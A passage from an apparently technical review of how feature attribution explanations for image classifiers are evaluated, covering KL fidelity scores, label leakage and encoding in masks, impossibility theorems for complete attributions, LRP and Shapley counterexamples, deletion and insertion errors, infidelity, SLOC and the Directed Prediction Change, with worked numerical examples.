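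|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.10 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
| FullGrad, converted | 13.40 | 2.95 | 0.16 |
| AGI, converted | 10.66 | 3.06 | 0.08 |
| FRESH | 2.55 | 3.61 | 0.08 |
| SHAP, converted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| BagNet | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The first column led You and colleagues to conclude that the groups in Sum-of-Parts don't leak information about the label, but the second column contradicts this. A linear probe, the simplest of the three, is right 26 times as often as guessing, and almost as often as with the masks from FullGrad. Because the linear and transformer results hardly distinguish between the methods, You and colleagues set them aside. But one successful probe proves that the information is there, even if the others fail, since they may only have trained badly. The highest accuracy of the three is therefore the one to use for each method. By this measure, Sum-of-Parts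 leaks less than FullGrad, at 2.62 against 13.40 per cent, but more than SHAP or BagNet.

The convolutional probe may well have failed to train on the Sum-of-Parts masks, since it did no better than guessing. Masks that follow an object's outline should reveal something about what the object is, and You et al. report that these masks overlap with the outlined objects more than those of any other method (0.630, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.511 for FullGrad).

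Some leakage of this sort is harmless. A mask in the shape of a fish reveals the class, but so do the pixels inside it. Nauta and colleagues list a similar test of explanation quality, in which a separate classifier predicts the class from the explanation. High accuracy in that test means that the explanation distinguishes well between classes. Elsewhere in their survey, they treat class information in a mask's shape as a flaw because it can distort tests that delete features. High accuracy from the masks alone is therefore ambiguous. Low accuracy doesn't rule out harmful leakage either, because the probes don't receive the group weights.

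### Later work on encoded answers

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a more precise criterion in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the answer if the choice of features helps predict the label even when the values of those features are already known. The fish-shaped mask may not meet this criterion, because the visible pixels may already identify the fish. The single pixel from L2X clearly encodes the answer, because its position predicts the digit and its brightness does not.

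This criterion also shows how an explanation can pass the probing test and still encode the answer. For example, each picture in a dataset might contain two squares, both red or both blue at random, and a letter, A or B, that determines the class. A generator reveals only one square. For A, it reveals the left square if the squares are red and the right one if they are blue. For B, it does the opposite. Each square is visible half the time in both classes, so a probe that receives only the masks can only guess the class. But the visible square's color and position together identify the hidden letter, since a red square on the left, for instance, appears only when the letter is A.

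Puli and colleagues also prove that EVAL-X and two other tests, ROAR and a score based on FRESH, don't reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. ROAR trains a new model on the masked inputs, so the new model can learn the encoding, as Jethani and colleagues had already pointed out. Puli and colleagues propose a replacement, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks the two kinds correctly. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a large language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

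*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown how easily an encoded explanation can pass EVAL-X. One of its methods selects words by how strongly they are associated with the model's predicted label, and uses nothing else from the model. On a dataset of film reviews, ten such words were enough for EVAL-X to reach 83.7 per cent accuracy, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. EVAL-X does not flag the words because they do suggest the label, but nothing in the procedure checks whether the model relied on them.

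In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace part of the problem to the values that replace hidden features. If the replacement is always zero, the predictor can learn to treat the zero as a signal. In their example, the temperature determines whether hot or iced drinks drive a café's profit. A selector and predictor trained together can hide the temperature only on warm days, so that a zero means "warm". Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual training objective can favour leaving out important features of this kind, and derive a lower bound on how often the best solution does so.

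To limit leakage, *Hide&Seek* fills each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from the data, which makes it harder to tell which features are hidden. Leakage would be impossible if these values also fitted the visible features, but such values are hard to generate, so *Hide&Seek* draws each one independently. A predictor could in principle detect unlikely combinations, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features. Sum-of-Parts always replaces hidden features with black, so the backbone can easily detect the shape of each mask. Freezing the backbone prevents it from learning what the shapes mean, but random replacements would make the shapes harder to detect.

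One could also test Sum-of-Parts directly for hidden influences by changing only the patches outside every group with a non-zero weight and running the whole network again. If the groups and weights stayed the same, the output would too, because none of its terms uses those patches. Any change in the output must therefore come from the choice of groups and weights, which the attribution scores don't explain.

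## What a good or bad score says about faithfulness

In a self-attributing network, a zero score reflects how the network computes its output, although the choice of groups can still leak the answer. For attributions computed afterwards, a zero score need not reflect the model's computation, because anyone can bring the score to zero without learning anything about the model.

### Perfect scores for made-up attributions

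One way to do it is to spread the residual evenly over the features. If a picture has d patches and the residual for class c is r_c, subtract r_c / d from every patch's score for that class:

α′ᵢ,c = αᵢ,c − r_c / d, so that Σ α′ᵢ,c = f_c

In the first photograph of the cat, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the sums for cat and rabbit were each 0.5 below the logit. Adding 0.125 to each of the four patch scores for those two classes lowers the KL fidelity score from 0.025 nats to zero. The ears still have the highest score for cat and the background the lowest. With 196 patches instead of four, the correction would be about 0.003 per patch, too little to see in a heatmap.

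The correction shifts every patch's score in a column by the same amount, so it doesn't change the patches' order or the result of any test that uses only the order. It would take AMPE, which has the worst published score on ImageNet, from 13.671 to zero without changing its insertion and deletion results. Rescaling each class's scores to give the right total also works, unless those scores sum to zero.

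A cruder method assigns the full logits to one corner patch and zero to every other patch. This attribution gets a perfect KL fidelity score of zero, even though it implies that the classifier used only that corner. Choosing any other of the 196 patches would give the same score. Covering the chosen patch and running the model again would show that the attribution is wrong, but the KL fidelity score doesn't include this test.

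A score of zero constrains an attribution very little. An attribution for 196 patches and 1,000 classes consists of 196,000 numbers. A zero score requires only that the residual be the same in every class, which gives 999 equations. The other 195,001 numbers can take any values.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still hide the model's bias. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the example of a credit model that has learned to give everyone from a certain ethnic group a low score. Most members of the group in the data also have low incomes, so a simple surrogate can match the model's outputs well from income alone, which makes the model look unbiased. Summed attribution scores can hide the bias in the same way, because moving the whole penalty from ethnicity to income leaves every total unchanged.

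### Exact sums that contradict each other

Even principled attribution methods can agree on the total and contradict each other on the features, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean more when it comes from one of them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the network's output, dividing the amount at each step among that step's inputs so that the total stays the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. When two numbers are multiplied, LRP's rule gives each of them half the amount.

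| How the network multiplies | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

In the top row, the 4 receives 12 at the last multiplication, and the other 12 is split equally between the 2 and the 3. In the bottom row, the 2 is multiplied last, so it receives 12, and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each. Both networks compute the same function and both attributions sum exactly to the output, but the 4 is twice as important as the 2 in one attribution and half as important in the other.

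The paper compares these scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one input is set to zero. Here each input gets 24, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. The order of multiplication does not affect the leave-one-out scores.

The attention layers of transformers such as BERT contain products of this kind. On small attention networks for handwritten digits, LRP again gave different scores when only the order of multiplication changed. In BERT models trained on film reviews, a variant that passes nothing back through the attention weights agreed better with leave-one-out than one that does, but it did worse on insertion and deletion. Summed scores can't show which variant is more faithful, because both are built to preserve the total.

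Removing features one at a time in different orders is a general way to get contradictory attributions with the same sum. Each feature's score is the drop in output when it is removed, and the scores add up to the difference between the outputs on the full and empty inputs. Suppose again that the cat logit is 4 when ears and face are both visible and 0 otherwise. Removing the ears first gives them a score of 4 and the face 0, and removing the face first gives the reverse. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that scores from one fixed order satisfy both the condition on the total and consistency, the property that Lundberg and Lee wanted from SHAP. These scores fail only symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that play equal roles.

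Shapley values restore symmetry by averaging over all the orders, but even exact Shapley values can credit a feature that has no influence on the output at hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a function of two features that shows this. With their free parameter set to 1, it is:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
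|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the first feature is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. The average output over the four rows is 0. Learning the first feature raises the expected output from 0 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 2 to 1 if the second is known, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning the second feature raises the expected output from 0 to 2 if the first is unknown and doesn't change it if the first is known, so its Shapley value is 1. Because the average output is 0, the two scores sum exactly to the output without a baseline term. Yet changing the first feature would change the output to 3, and changing the second would have no effect.

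The arithmetic is correct. The Shapley value averages over inputs in which the first feature is 0, where the second feature matters a great deal. Whether that makes the scores misleading depends on how the reader interprets them. Létoffé and colleagues call them unsatisfactory and prove that similar cases exist for yes-or-no classifiers and for smooth regression models.

Attribution methods also often disagree in ordinary use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

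### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result about what complete methods can reveal about a model's behaviour near an input. It considers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A user sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that raising a feature slightly would raise the output or that it would lower it.

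The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions that behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The table gives three made-up models, each linear between the listed points, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

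| Model | Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −2 |

Near the input, A rises and B falls, but they have the same score. C behaves exactly like A near the input, but its score has the opposite sign. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which does not affect the slope at 2. The argument extends to many features by linearity, since each feature in a sum of one-feature functions gets the score of its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any set of scores is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

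It follows that no rule for reading the scores can be reliable. Call a rule's sensitivity the probability that it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity the probability that it rules out one that is absent, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing with a biased coin that lands on "rising" 70 per cent of the time uses no information about the model, yet its sensitivity of 0.7 and specificity of 0.3 already reach the limit. Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the practical tasks of advising people what to change to get a better decision and checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

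This is awkward for the KL fidelity score because the methods in the theorem do best on it. When the baseline logits are added back to the sum, a complete method gets a perfect score of zero on A, B and C. An attribution can therefore score perfectly without distinguishing a rising output from a falling one.

However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that models like B and C exist in the class, but not that any particular trained network is one of them. The result for SHAP covers only the common form that fills in missing features independently of the visible ones. A plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it does give the right direction for very small changes. Querying the models directly also gives the answer, since running them at 2.1 returns 3.1 for A and 2.9 for B.

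Linear models are another exception. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, and anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove something similar for nearly linear models. They add a third requirement, that a feature with no effect on the output anywhere gets a score of zero. All methods that meet the three requirements and don't react too sharply to small changes in the model give nearly the same scores, with an error that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. Completeness helps determine the scores in that setting, but only together with the other two requirements. Spreading the residual evenly violates the third requirement, because features the model ignores get a share.

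*InstaSHAP (2025)* raises a different objection, that the theorem tests scores on something they don't measure, because its hypotheses concern a whole neighbourhood while a SHAP value describes only one point. This is a fair defence of SHAP's definition, but it is less help to a loan applicant who wants to know what would happen with a higher income, which is a question about other points.

Later work has examined what else a user must know for the scores to be useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's predictions on other inputs more than the explained prediction alone does. By this definition, exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow trees. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general,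 but become informative if the user knows that the function's slopes and curvatures are small.

Stability can take the place of simplicity. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines SHAP values as locally stable if none of them changes by more than a set tolerance within a region around the input. Because the values and the average output sum to the prediction, the prediction can't change by more than the sum of the tolerances within that region. For example, if four SHAP values each change by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.4. This bound relies on the exact sum, but an exact sum doesn't make the SHAP values stable, and they often aren't. In one example from the paper, the SHAP value for a patient's age is positive for some of the 50 most similar patients and negative for others, even among patients of almost the same age.

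### Poor scores for accurate attributions

Likewise, a poor fidelity score does not reliably mean that an attribution is unfaithful. Multiplying a perfect attribution's scores by ten raised its error to 2.54 nats, and leaving out the baseline logits added 0.073 nats to the error of a complete attribution. Both attributions still identified the right features and ranked them correctly.

An extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns logits of 3, 0 and 0. No patch has any effect, so the only accurate attribution is zero everywhere, which scores 0.73 nats. An attribution that divides the 3 equally among the patches gets a perfect score of zero, although it wrongly credits every patch with influence. The KL fidelity score ranks the wrong attribution higher because it requires the features to account for the full logits, including any part that does not depend on the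 image. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction, and this classifier is a simple example.

Gradients are a less contrived case. Potyka and colleagues define two kinds of faithfulness. Qualitative faithfulness means that increasing a feature raises the output if its score is positive and lowers it if its score is negative. Quantitative faithfulness means that the size of each score is proportional to the change in output when its feature changes. Neither definition involves the sum of the scores. They prove that for differentiable classifiers on continuous data, a quantitatively faithful method is either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the model.

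Suppose a classifier takes two lengths as input, both 2 centimetres. The cat logit is 2 times the first length, the dog logit is the second length, and the rabbit logit is always 0, which gives logits of 4, 2 and 0. The gradients are 2 for cat and 1 for dog, and they describe this linear model exactly. Summing them for each class gives 2, 1 and 0, which scores 0.116 nats. If the lengths are in millimetres, the weights become 0.2 and 0.1 and the score rises to 0.58. In metres, the weights are 200 and 100 and the score is 14.5, worse than anything in the published table. The model's prediction is the same in all three units. Multiplying each gradient by its length gives 4 and 2 in any unit, so the score is always zero.

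Leave-one-out scores can also have poor fidelity because they count a joint effect once for every feature involved. If the logit for one class is the product of 1, 1 and 2, and the logit for the other class is fixed at 0, removing any factor lowers the first logit by 2, so the three scores sum to 6 instead of 2. The KL fidelity score is 0.352 nats, slightly worse than the 0.328 of an empty attribution. Both LRP attributions of this product score zero, the best possible value, even though they contradict each other. Each leave-one-out score still correctly measures the effect of removing that factor.

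### What the score can refute and support

A high score refutes the claim that these numbers, as given, are additive contributions to these logits. If the claim were true, the sums would equal the logits, apart from a constant shared by all the classes, and the score would be zero. The refutation applies only to the numbers as given, because the error may come from a display step, a missing baseline or a script that compares two different networks.

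How much a poor score counts against a set of attributions depends on whether anyone claimed that they add up to the model's prediction. A bank makes that claim when it tells an applicant that income took 0.9 off the logit for "approve", and so does anyone who presents a bar chart whose bars are supposed to build up to the prediction. The claim for Integrated Gradients is weaker, that its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. RISE and Grad-CAM come with no claim about totals, so a poor score means only that users shouldn't add up the heatmap.

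A zero score is necessary for the claim but not sufficient, as the attribution with everything in one corner shows. From their zeros, You and colleagues conclude that only self-attributing networks "faithfully match predictions". This is sound as a conclusion about matching, but showing that the attributions reflect how the model reached its output requires a separate argument from the architecture. Because a divergence is never negative, errors can't cancel out, so an average of exactly zero guarantees a match on every input tested.

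A low score above zero also limits the gap between the two probabilities for any class. By Pinsker's inequality, that gap is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. In the worked example, the score of 0.073 gives a limit of 0.19, and the actual gap for cat is 0.16. If the published scores are in nats, SHAP's score of 0.015 on ImageNet means that its largest gap across classes averages at most 9 percentage points.

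This guarantee covers the probabilities but not the logits. If one class's logit is the product of 2, 3 and 4 and the other class's logit stays at 0, the leave-one-out scores sum to 72 instead of 24. The KL fidelity score is still only about two billionths of a nat, because both totals put nearly all the probability on the first class. The KL score barely reflects this threefold error, so the residuals are also worth checking for confident models.

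Within these limits, the KL fidelity score has advantages over the usual tests, starting with the fact that it needs no altered inputs. Masking tests have to fill the hidden patches with something, and the model's output on a half-black picture may be poor evidence of how it processed the original. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods. The choice of filling can also change a test's result, as it did for LIME on ImageNet. Once the attributions are computed, the KL fidelity score uses no filling, step size or random mask, so two people with the same numbers will get the same result.

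The fidelity score also covers every class, whereas a masking test usually tracks only the predicted one. This matters when explaining why the model answered "cat" rather than "dog", because the explanation depends on the difference between the two classes' attribution scores, so both sets need to be accurate.

The measure adds most by detecting errors of scale. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the scores, and the Pearson correlation with leave-one-out, the main measure in the study of LRP, doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. Reading the scores as amounts requires a test that detects when they are all ten times too large.

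As You and colleagues point out, deletion also favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is, because removing those few makes the probability collapse at once. The KL fidelity score avoids this bias because it uses the sum of the attributions, and a logit of 4 is treated the same whether it comes from two patches or forty.

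## Checking the sums on parts of the input

The KL fidelity score checks only each class's total over the complete input. A stricter test is to cover part of the picture, run the model again and compare the change in each logit with the summed scores of the covered patches. In the first photograph of the cat, the ears score 0.9 for cat and the background −0.2, and swapping the two leaves the KL fidelity score unchanged. If covering the ears lowered the cat logit by exactly 0.9, the original attribution would match the change, while the swapped one, which predicts a rise of 0.2, would be off by 1.1.

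You and colleagues define two errors of this kind. For a set S of features,

deletion error = | f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ |

insertion error = | f(x with only S) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ |

Both sums run over the features in S. The function f gives the output for one class. Removing a feature means setting it to zero, so f(0) is the output with every feature removed. If the scores belong to groups of features, the deletion error includes the score of every group that loses at least one member, while the insertion error includes only the scores of complete groups. The total error is the sum of the errors over all possible sets.

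When S is the whole input, both errors reduce to the completeness check. The KL fidelity score, with the baseline logits added back, covers only this case. One can compute the same divergence for any other set by adding the baseline logits to the summed scores of the visible patches, applying the softmax and comparing the result with the model's probabilities for the masked picture. Suppose again that the cat logit is 4 when ears and face are both visible and 0 otherwise, and that the only other class always has a logit of 0. Scores of 2 and 2 give a divergence of zero on the full picture. With only the ears visible, the scores give a probability of 0.88 for cat, while the model gives 0.5, so the divergence is 0.43 nats.

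### A product of two features

Sometimes no attribution can pass the stricter test. One example is f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1 and removing either feature makes it 0. The table gives the deletion errors of four attributions.

| Scores of x₁ and x₂ | x₁ removed | x₂ removed | Both removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
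| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The total can't be lower than 1. If the scores are a and b, the errors for removing one feature are |1 − a| and |1 − b|, which add up to at least |2 − a − b|. The error for removing both is |1 − a − b|. Since 2 − a − b and 1 − a − b differ by 1, their absolute values add up to at least 1.

Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore sum exactly to the output but still have an unavoidable error on parts of the input. The total error is the same for scores of 1 and 0, which give one feature all the credit, and for the leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1, which sum to twice the output. Squaring the errors before adding them helps a little, because the even split then gets 0.5 and the other two get 1. Scores of two thirds each have the lowest total squared error, but they again don't sum to the output.

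### What the lower bounds show

You et al. extend this to more features. Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve. Any permissible solution of its dual, a companion problem, gives a lower bound on that error. They use such bounds for the deletion error of a product of d features, each 0 or 1, and for the insertion error of a sum of two products that share a third of the features.

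They computed the bounds for up to 20 features and fitted an exponential curve to each series:

- deletion error of a product: −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665 d), or about 185,000 at 20 features
- insertion error of a sum of two products: 4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198 d), or about 200 at 20 features

The theorems establish the bounds, but the exponential growth is a conjecture based on these fits. You et al. conclude from the theorems and the conjecture that networks with one score per feature "cannot model even simple polynomials".

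When every factor in a product is 1, removing one or more features lowers the output by 1. The factors are interchangeable, so equal scores do at least as well as any others. Most sets contain about half the features, so the best equal score for an even number of features d is 2/d, which makes the scores of any half of the features add up to 1. The total error is then exactly the number of ways to choose half the features, minus 1. That is 1 for two features, as in the table, and 184,755 for 20. The error grows exponentially with d, so the conjecture is true for products.

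The total error is summed over 2ᵈ sets, so it would grow exponentially even if the average error per set stayed the same. Its growth therefore doesn't show that attributions get worse as features are added. For products, the fitted total grows by a factor of 1.94 with each extra feature while the number of sets doubles, so the average falls. It is 0.31 at four features and 0.18 at 20, and would be about 0.06 at 196.

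The insertion bound is even weaker evidence. A sum of two products is zero for almost every set of visible features, so an attribution of all zeros is nearly always right. With 18 features, the total error of this attribution is 128 over 262,144 sets. For a single product, You and colleagues prove that all zeros give a total insertion error of at most 1, and that no attribution has a lower total. Splitting the output evenly among 20 features gives a total of 524,287, so a researcher who ranked attributions by this total would choose all zeros over the even split.

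A low average error can also be misleading. For the product of 20 features, scores of 0.1 each predict exactly the right drop in output when ten features are removed. When only one is removed, they predict a drop of 0.1, but the real drop is 1. Researchers should therefore report these errors separately for small, medium and large sets of removed features.

In the same example, the KL fidelity score conflicts with the deletion error, because no attribution can have both a perfect sum and the smallest possible deletion error. The scores that minimize the deletion error sum to 2, twice the output. Any non-negative scores with the correct sum of 1 have a total deletion error of 524,287, nearly three times the minimum, whether they divide the output evenly or give it all to one feature.

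You and colleagues attribute the problem to correlated features, but their theorems involve no data in which features could be correlated. The problem arises because the features interact by being multiplied together. You and colleagues contrast their result with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which needs models complex enough to behave differently near the input and far from it, whereas a single product is enough here.

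Scoring groups of features instead of individual features removes the error. A polynomial's deletion and insertion errors are both zero if each term has its own group, with the term's value as the score. For x₁ · x₂, a single group of both features with a score of 1 is correct for every set of features, because removing either feature removes the group's entire score.

This is a proof that suitable groups exist, and it has two limits. For a product of all the features, the only suitable group is the entire input, which gives no information about its parts. And a general function of visible and hidden patches can need as many as 2ᵈ − 1 terms, while Sum-of-Parts learns at most 20 groups. Measuring the two errors on its groups would show whether 20 come close for a real image classifier, but You and colleagues don't report them.

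### Averaging over many changes

Ancona and colleagues call the exact form of the deletion test sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property if its deletion error is zero for every set of n features. With n = 1, the scores must be the leave-one-out scores, and with n equal to the number of features, the property is completeness. No attribution for the product x₁ · x₂ can satisfy both, since n = 1 requires scores of 1 and 1 while n = 2 requires a sum of 1. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, note that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have the property for every n when the model is linear. In general, it holds for every n only if the effects of removing features are additive.

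Since exact agreement is rare, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output over many sets of the same size. A correlation misses errors of scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, replaced it with a squared error that does detect them. Their measure is infidelity:

INFD = E [ ( I · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

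I is a random change to the input, and Φ is the list of scores. The dot product I · Φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds the results to predict the change in output. The scores must therefore be rates, like gradients. Scores that are amounts, like those of Integrated Gradients, must first be divided by each feature's distance from the baseline.

The evaluator chooses the distribution of I, and this choice largely decides which method wins. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each the best possible for some kind of change, once their scores are converted between rates and amounts:

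| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| The whole input moves to the baseline | Any complete attribution |
| One feature changes very slightly | Gradient |
| One feature drops to zero | Leave-one-out |
| Random sets drop to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |

The ranking of two attributions by infidelity can reverse when the type of change to the input differs, as the product x₁ · x₂ shows at x₁ = x₂ = 1. If the change removes x₁, x₂ or both with equal probability, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.17, and the gradient's scores of 1 and 1 have 0.33. If the change is instead independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the infidelity is 0.0216 for the scores of 0.5 and 0.0016 for the gradient. Each attribution has the lower infidelity for the kind of change it describes, so an infidelity value means little without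 the distribution of changes used to compute it.

The top row of the table repeats the completeness check for one class, so it adds almost nothing for an evaluator who has already computed the KL fidelity score with the baseline logits added back. Infidelity becomes informative when the changes to the input vary.

### Building an attribution from partial sums

Partial sums can also serve as a target. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argue that completeness of the whole map is too weak a requirement, since one can rescale even a flat map to satisfy it, and they require it of many parts of the map at once. For a mask m, which is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, they define the completeness gap as

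gap(m) = f(x with only m visible) − f(b) − Σ aᵢ mᵢ

Here f is the probability of the class, b is a black image and aᵢ is the score of pixel i. This is the insertion error of You et al., except for the sign and the use of probabilities.

The motivating example is a picture of an owl. The model's response (its probability for an image minus its probability for a black image) is 0.8 on the full picture and on three copies with different outer regions covered. If no score is negative and the scores in the visible part of each of the four images sum to 0.8, every region covered in any copy must have a score of zero. The whole 0.8 then falls on the central stripe that is visible in all four images, which contains the owl. The four sums don't determine how the 0.8 is divided within the stripe.

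On real pictures, usually no map makes the gap zero for every mask. The method, SLOC, therefore draws random masks made of patches, runs the model on each masked picture and looks for the map that minimizes the average of gap(m)² / 2|m|, where |m| is the number of visible pixels. Dividing by |m| gives more weight to masks with few visible pixels, because they provide more information about each of those pixels. Two penalties favour maps with few large values and smooth transitions. The search takes 500 steps and needs no gradients from the model, because the model's outputs on the masked pictures stay fixed. Without the penalties, this is close to the regression that LIME uses.

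Haddad and colleagues compare SLOC with 14 other methods. The table shows the standard version of SLOC next to its best competitor on each test. LTX and extremal perturbations learn which regions to mask, DIX applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to a network's inner layers, and Transformer Attribution traces relevance back through attention layers.

| Test | Network and data | SLOC | Best other method |
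|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | DenseNet201, ImageNet | 60.53 | 59.69 (LTX) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | DenseNet201, ImageNet | 9.12 | 10.36 (DIX) |
| Insertion | ViT-Small, ImageNet | 66.51 | 60.80 (extremal perturbations) |
| Deletion | ViT-Small, ImageNet | 12.47 | 14.86 (DIX) |
| Insertion | ViT-Small, Pascal VOC | 44.58 | 36.55 (extremal perturbations) |
| Deletion | ViT-Small, Pascal VOC | 5.09 | 6.74 (DIX) |
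| FunnyBirds (higher is better) | ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.73 (extremal perturbations) |
| FunnyBirds | ViT-Base | 0.88 | 0.87 (DIX, Transformer Attribution) |
| Overlap with objects (higher is better) | ResNet50, ImageNet-Seg | 0.56 | 0.66 (DIX) |

SLOC leads on insertion and deletion in all three settings, though LTX does slightly better on two other masking tests with DenseNet201. SLOC's wins are partly due to its method, which fits the map to the model's outputs on masked pictures, because the tests also mask pictures. FunnyBirds is a more independent test that uses artificial birds with removable parts, such as beaks and wings. The classifiers are trained on pictures that include birds with missing parts, so the test pictures are similar to their training data. SLOC's lead there is 0.05 with one network and 0.01 with the other. Its poor overlap with outlined objects matters less, since overlap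 measures plausibility, not fidelity.

A variant called SLOCm scores higher still, at 65.79 on insertion with DenseNet201. It computes insertion minus deletion for the picture it is explaining, at intervals during the search, and keeps the map with the best result. Its insertion and deletion scores therefore can't be compared fairly with those of methods that don't use these metrics to produce their maps.

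SLOC's scores approximate changes in one class's probability, so they are unsuitable for the KL fidelity score as they stand. The same procedure would work on logits, and since each masked run already returns the logits of every class, only the search would have to be repeated.

### Tests that use the order of the scores

Insertion and deletion curves, which track the model's probability as features are added or removed in order of their scores, are much more common than partial sums. They test less, because they use the scores only to rank the features.

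Deletion is biased towards models that use few features. Suppose one classifier relies on a single patch out of ten, and its probability falls from 1 to 0 when that patch is removed. Another relies equally on all ten and loses 0.1 with each. Even with perfectly accurate attributions for both, the areas under the deletion curves are 0.05 and 0.5. You et al. make this objection only to deletion, but insertion has the same bias in this example, with areas of 0.95 and 0.5. The curves can therefore compare attributions of one model, but not of different models. The comparison between Sum-of-Parts and the converted post-hoc methods is between different models.

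Deletion curves can also count a correct gradient score as a mistake. Suppose a model's output is 2x, the input is x = −1, and the feature is removed by replacing it with its average, 0. The gradient is 2, which correctly shows that raising x raises the output. Replacing −1 with 0 raises x, so the output rises from −2 to 0, but the deletion test treats a high score as correct only if removing the feature lowers the output.

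Iselborn and colleagues correct for this with the Directed Prediction Change (DPC). The ordinary prediction change at step t, PC, is the output after the step minus the output before it. They multiply it by two signs:

DPC = sign(score of the feature) × sign(direction of the change) × PC

A step counts in the attribution's favour when the output moves in the direction the score predicts. The final result compares the curve from removing the most important features first with the curve from removing the least important first. Higher values are better.

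They tested the measure on 4,744 configurations of seven attribution methods. The data were credit records with 20 features and photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each. The gradient is the accepted correct explanation for the linear credit model, but the ordinary measure rated it barely above random scores. DPC rated it well above the other methods.

DPC is also faster than Infidelity. Infidelity relies on random samples, and on the photographs Iselborn and colleagues needed 640 model evaluations per explanation to get usable values. With fewer, the error ranges of different methods overlapped too much to tell the methods apart. DPC is deterministic and needs 40 evaluations. On one graphics processor, it cut the mean running time from 4,925 to 594 seconds, a factor of 8.3, and the median by a factor of 9.9.

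Iselborn and colleagues overstate the case when they say that DPC measures the same property as infidelity under small changes. DPC uses only the order and signs of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten leaves DPC unchanged but can make infidelity much worse. The measured agreement is also moderate. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so if they measured the same property, their rank correlation should be close to −1. For methods other than LIME, it lies between −0.42 and −0.71 on the four models. For LIME's configurations, it is −0.83 and 0.70 on the two credit models and −0.07 and −0.64 on the two image models. The 0.70 means that configurations that do better on one measure tend to do worse on the other.

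Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the infidelity measure, because many of its values were nearly identical. Another possible cause is that they computed the attributions on logits but evaluated them on probabilities. This mismatch hardly affects a measure based on order and sign, but it can affect infidelity, which compares amounts, because a logit can change by 3 when the probability changes by 0.01.

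DPC is less accurate on images, as they acknowledge. Each step on an image replaces many pixels at once, and DPC sums the pixels' scores and sums their changes before taking the signs, so pixels that change in opposite directions cancel out.

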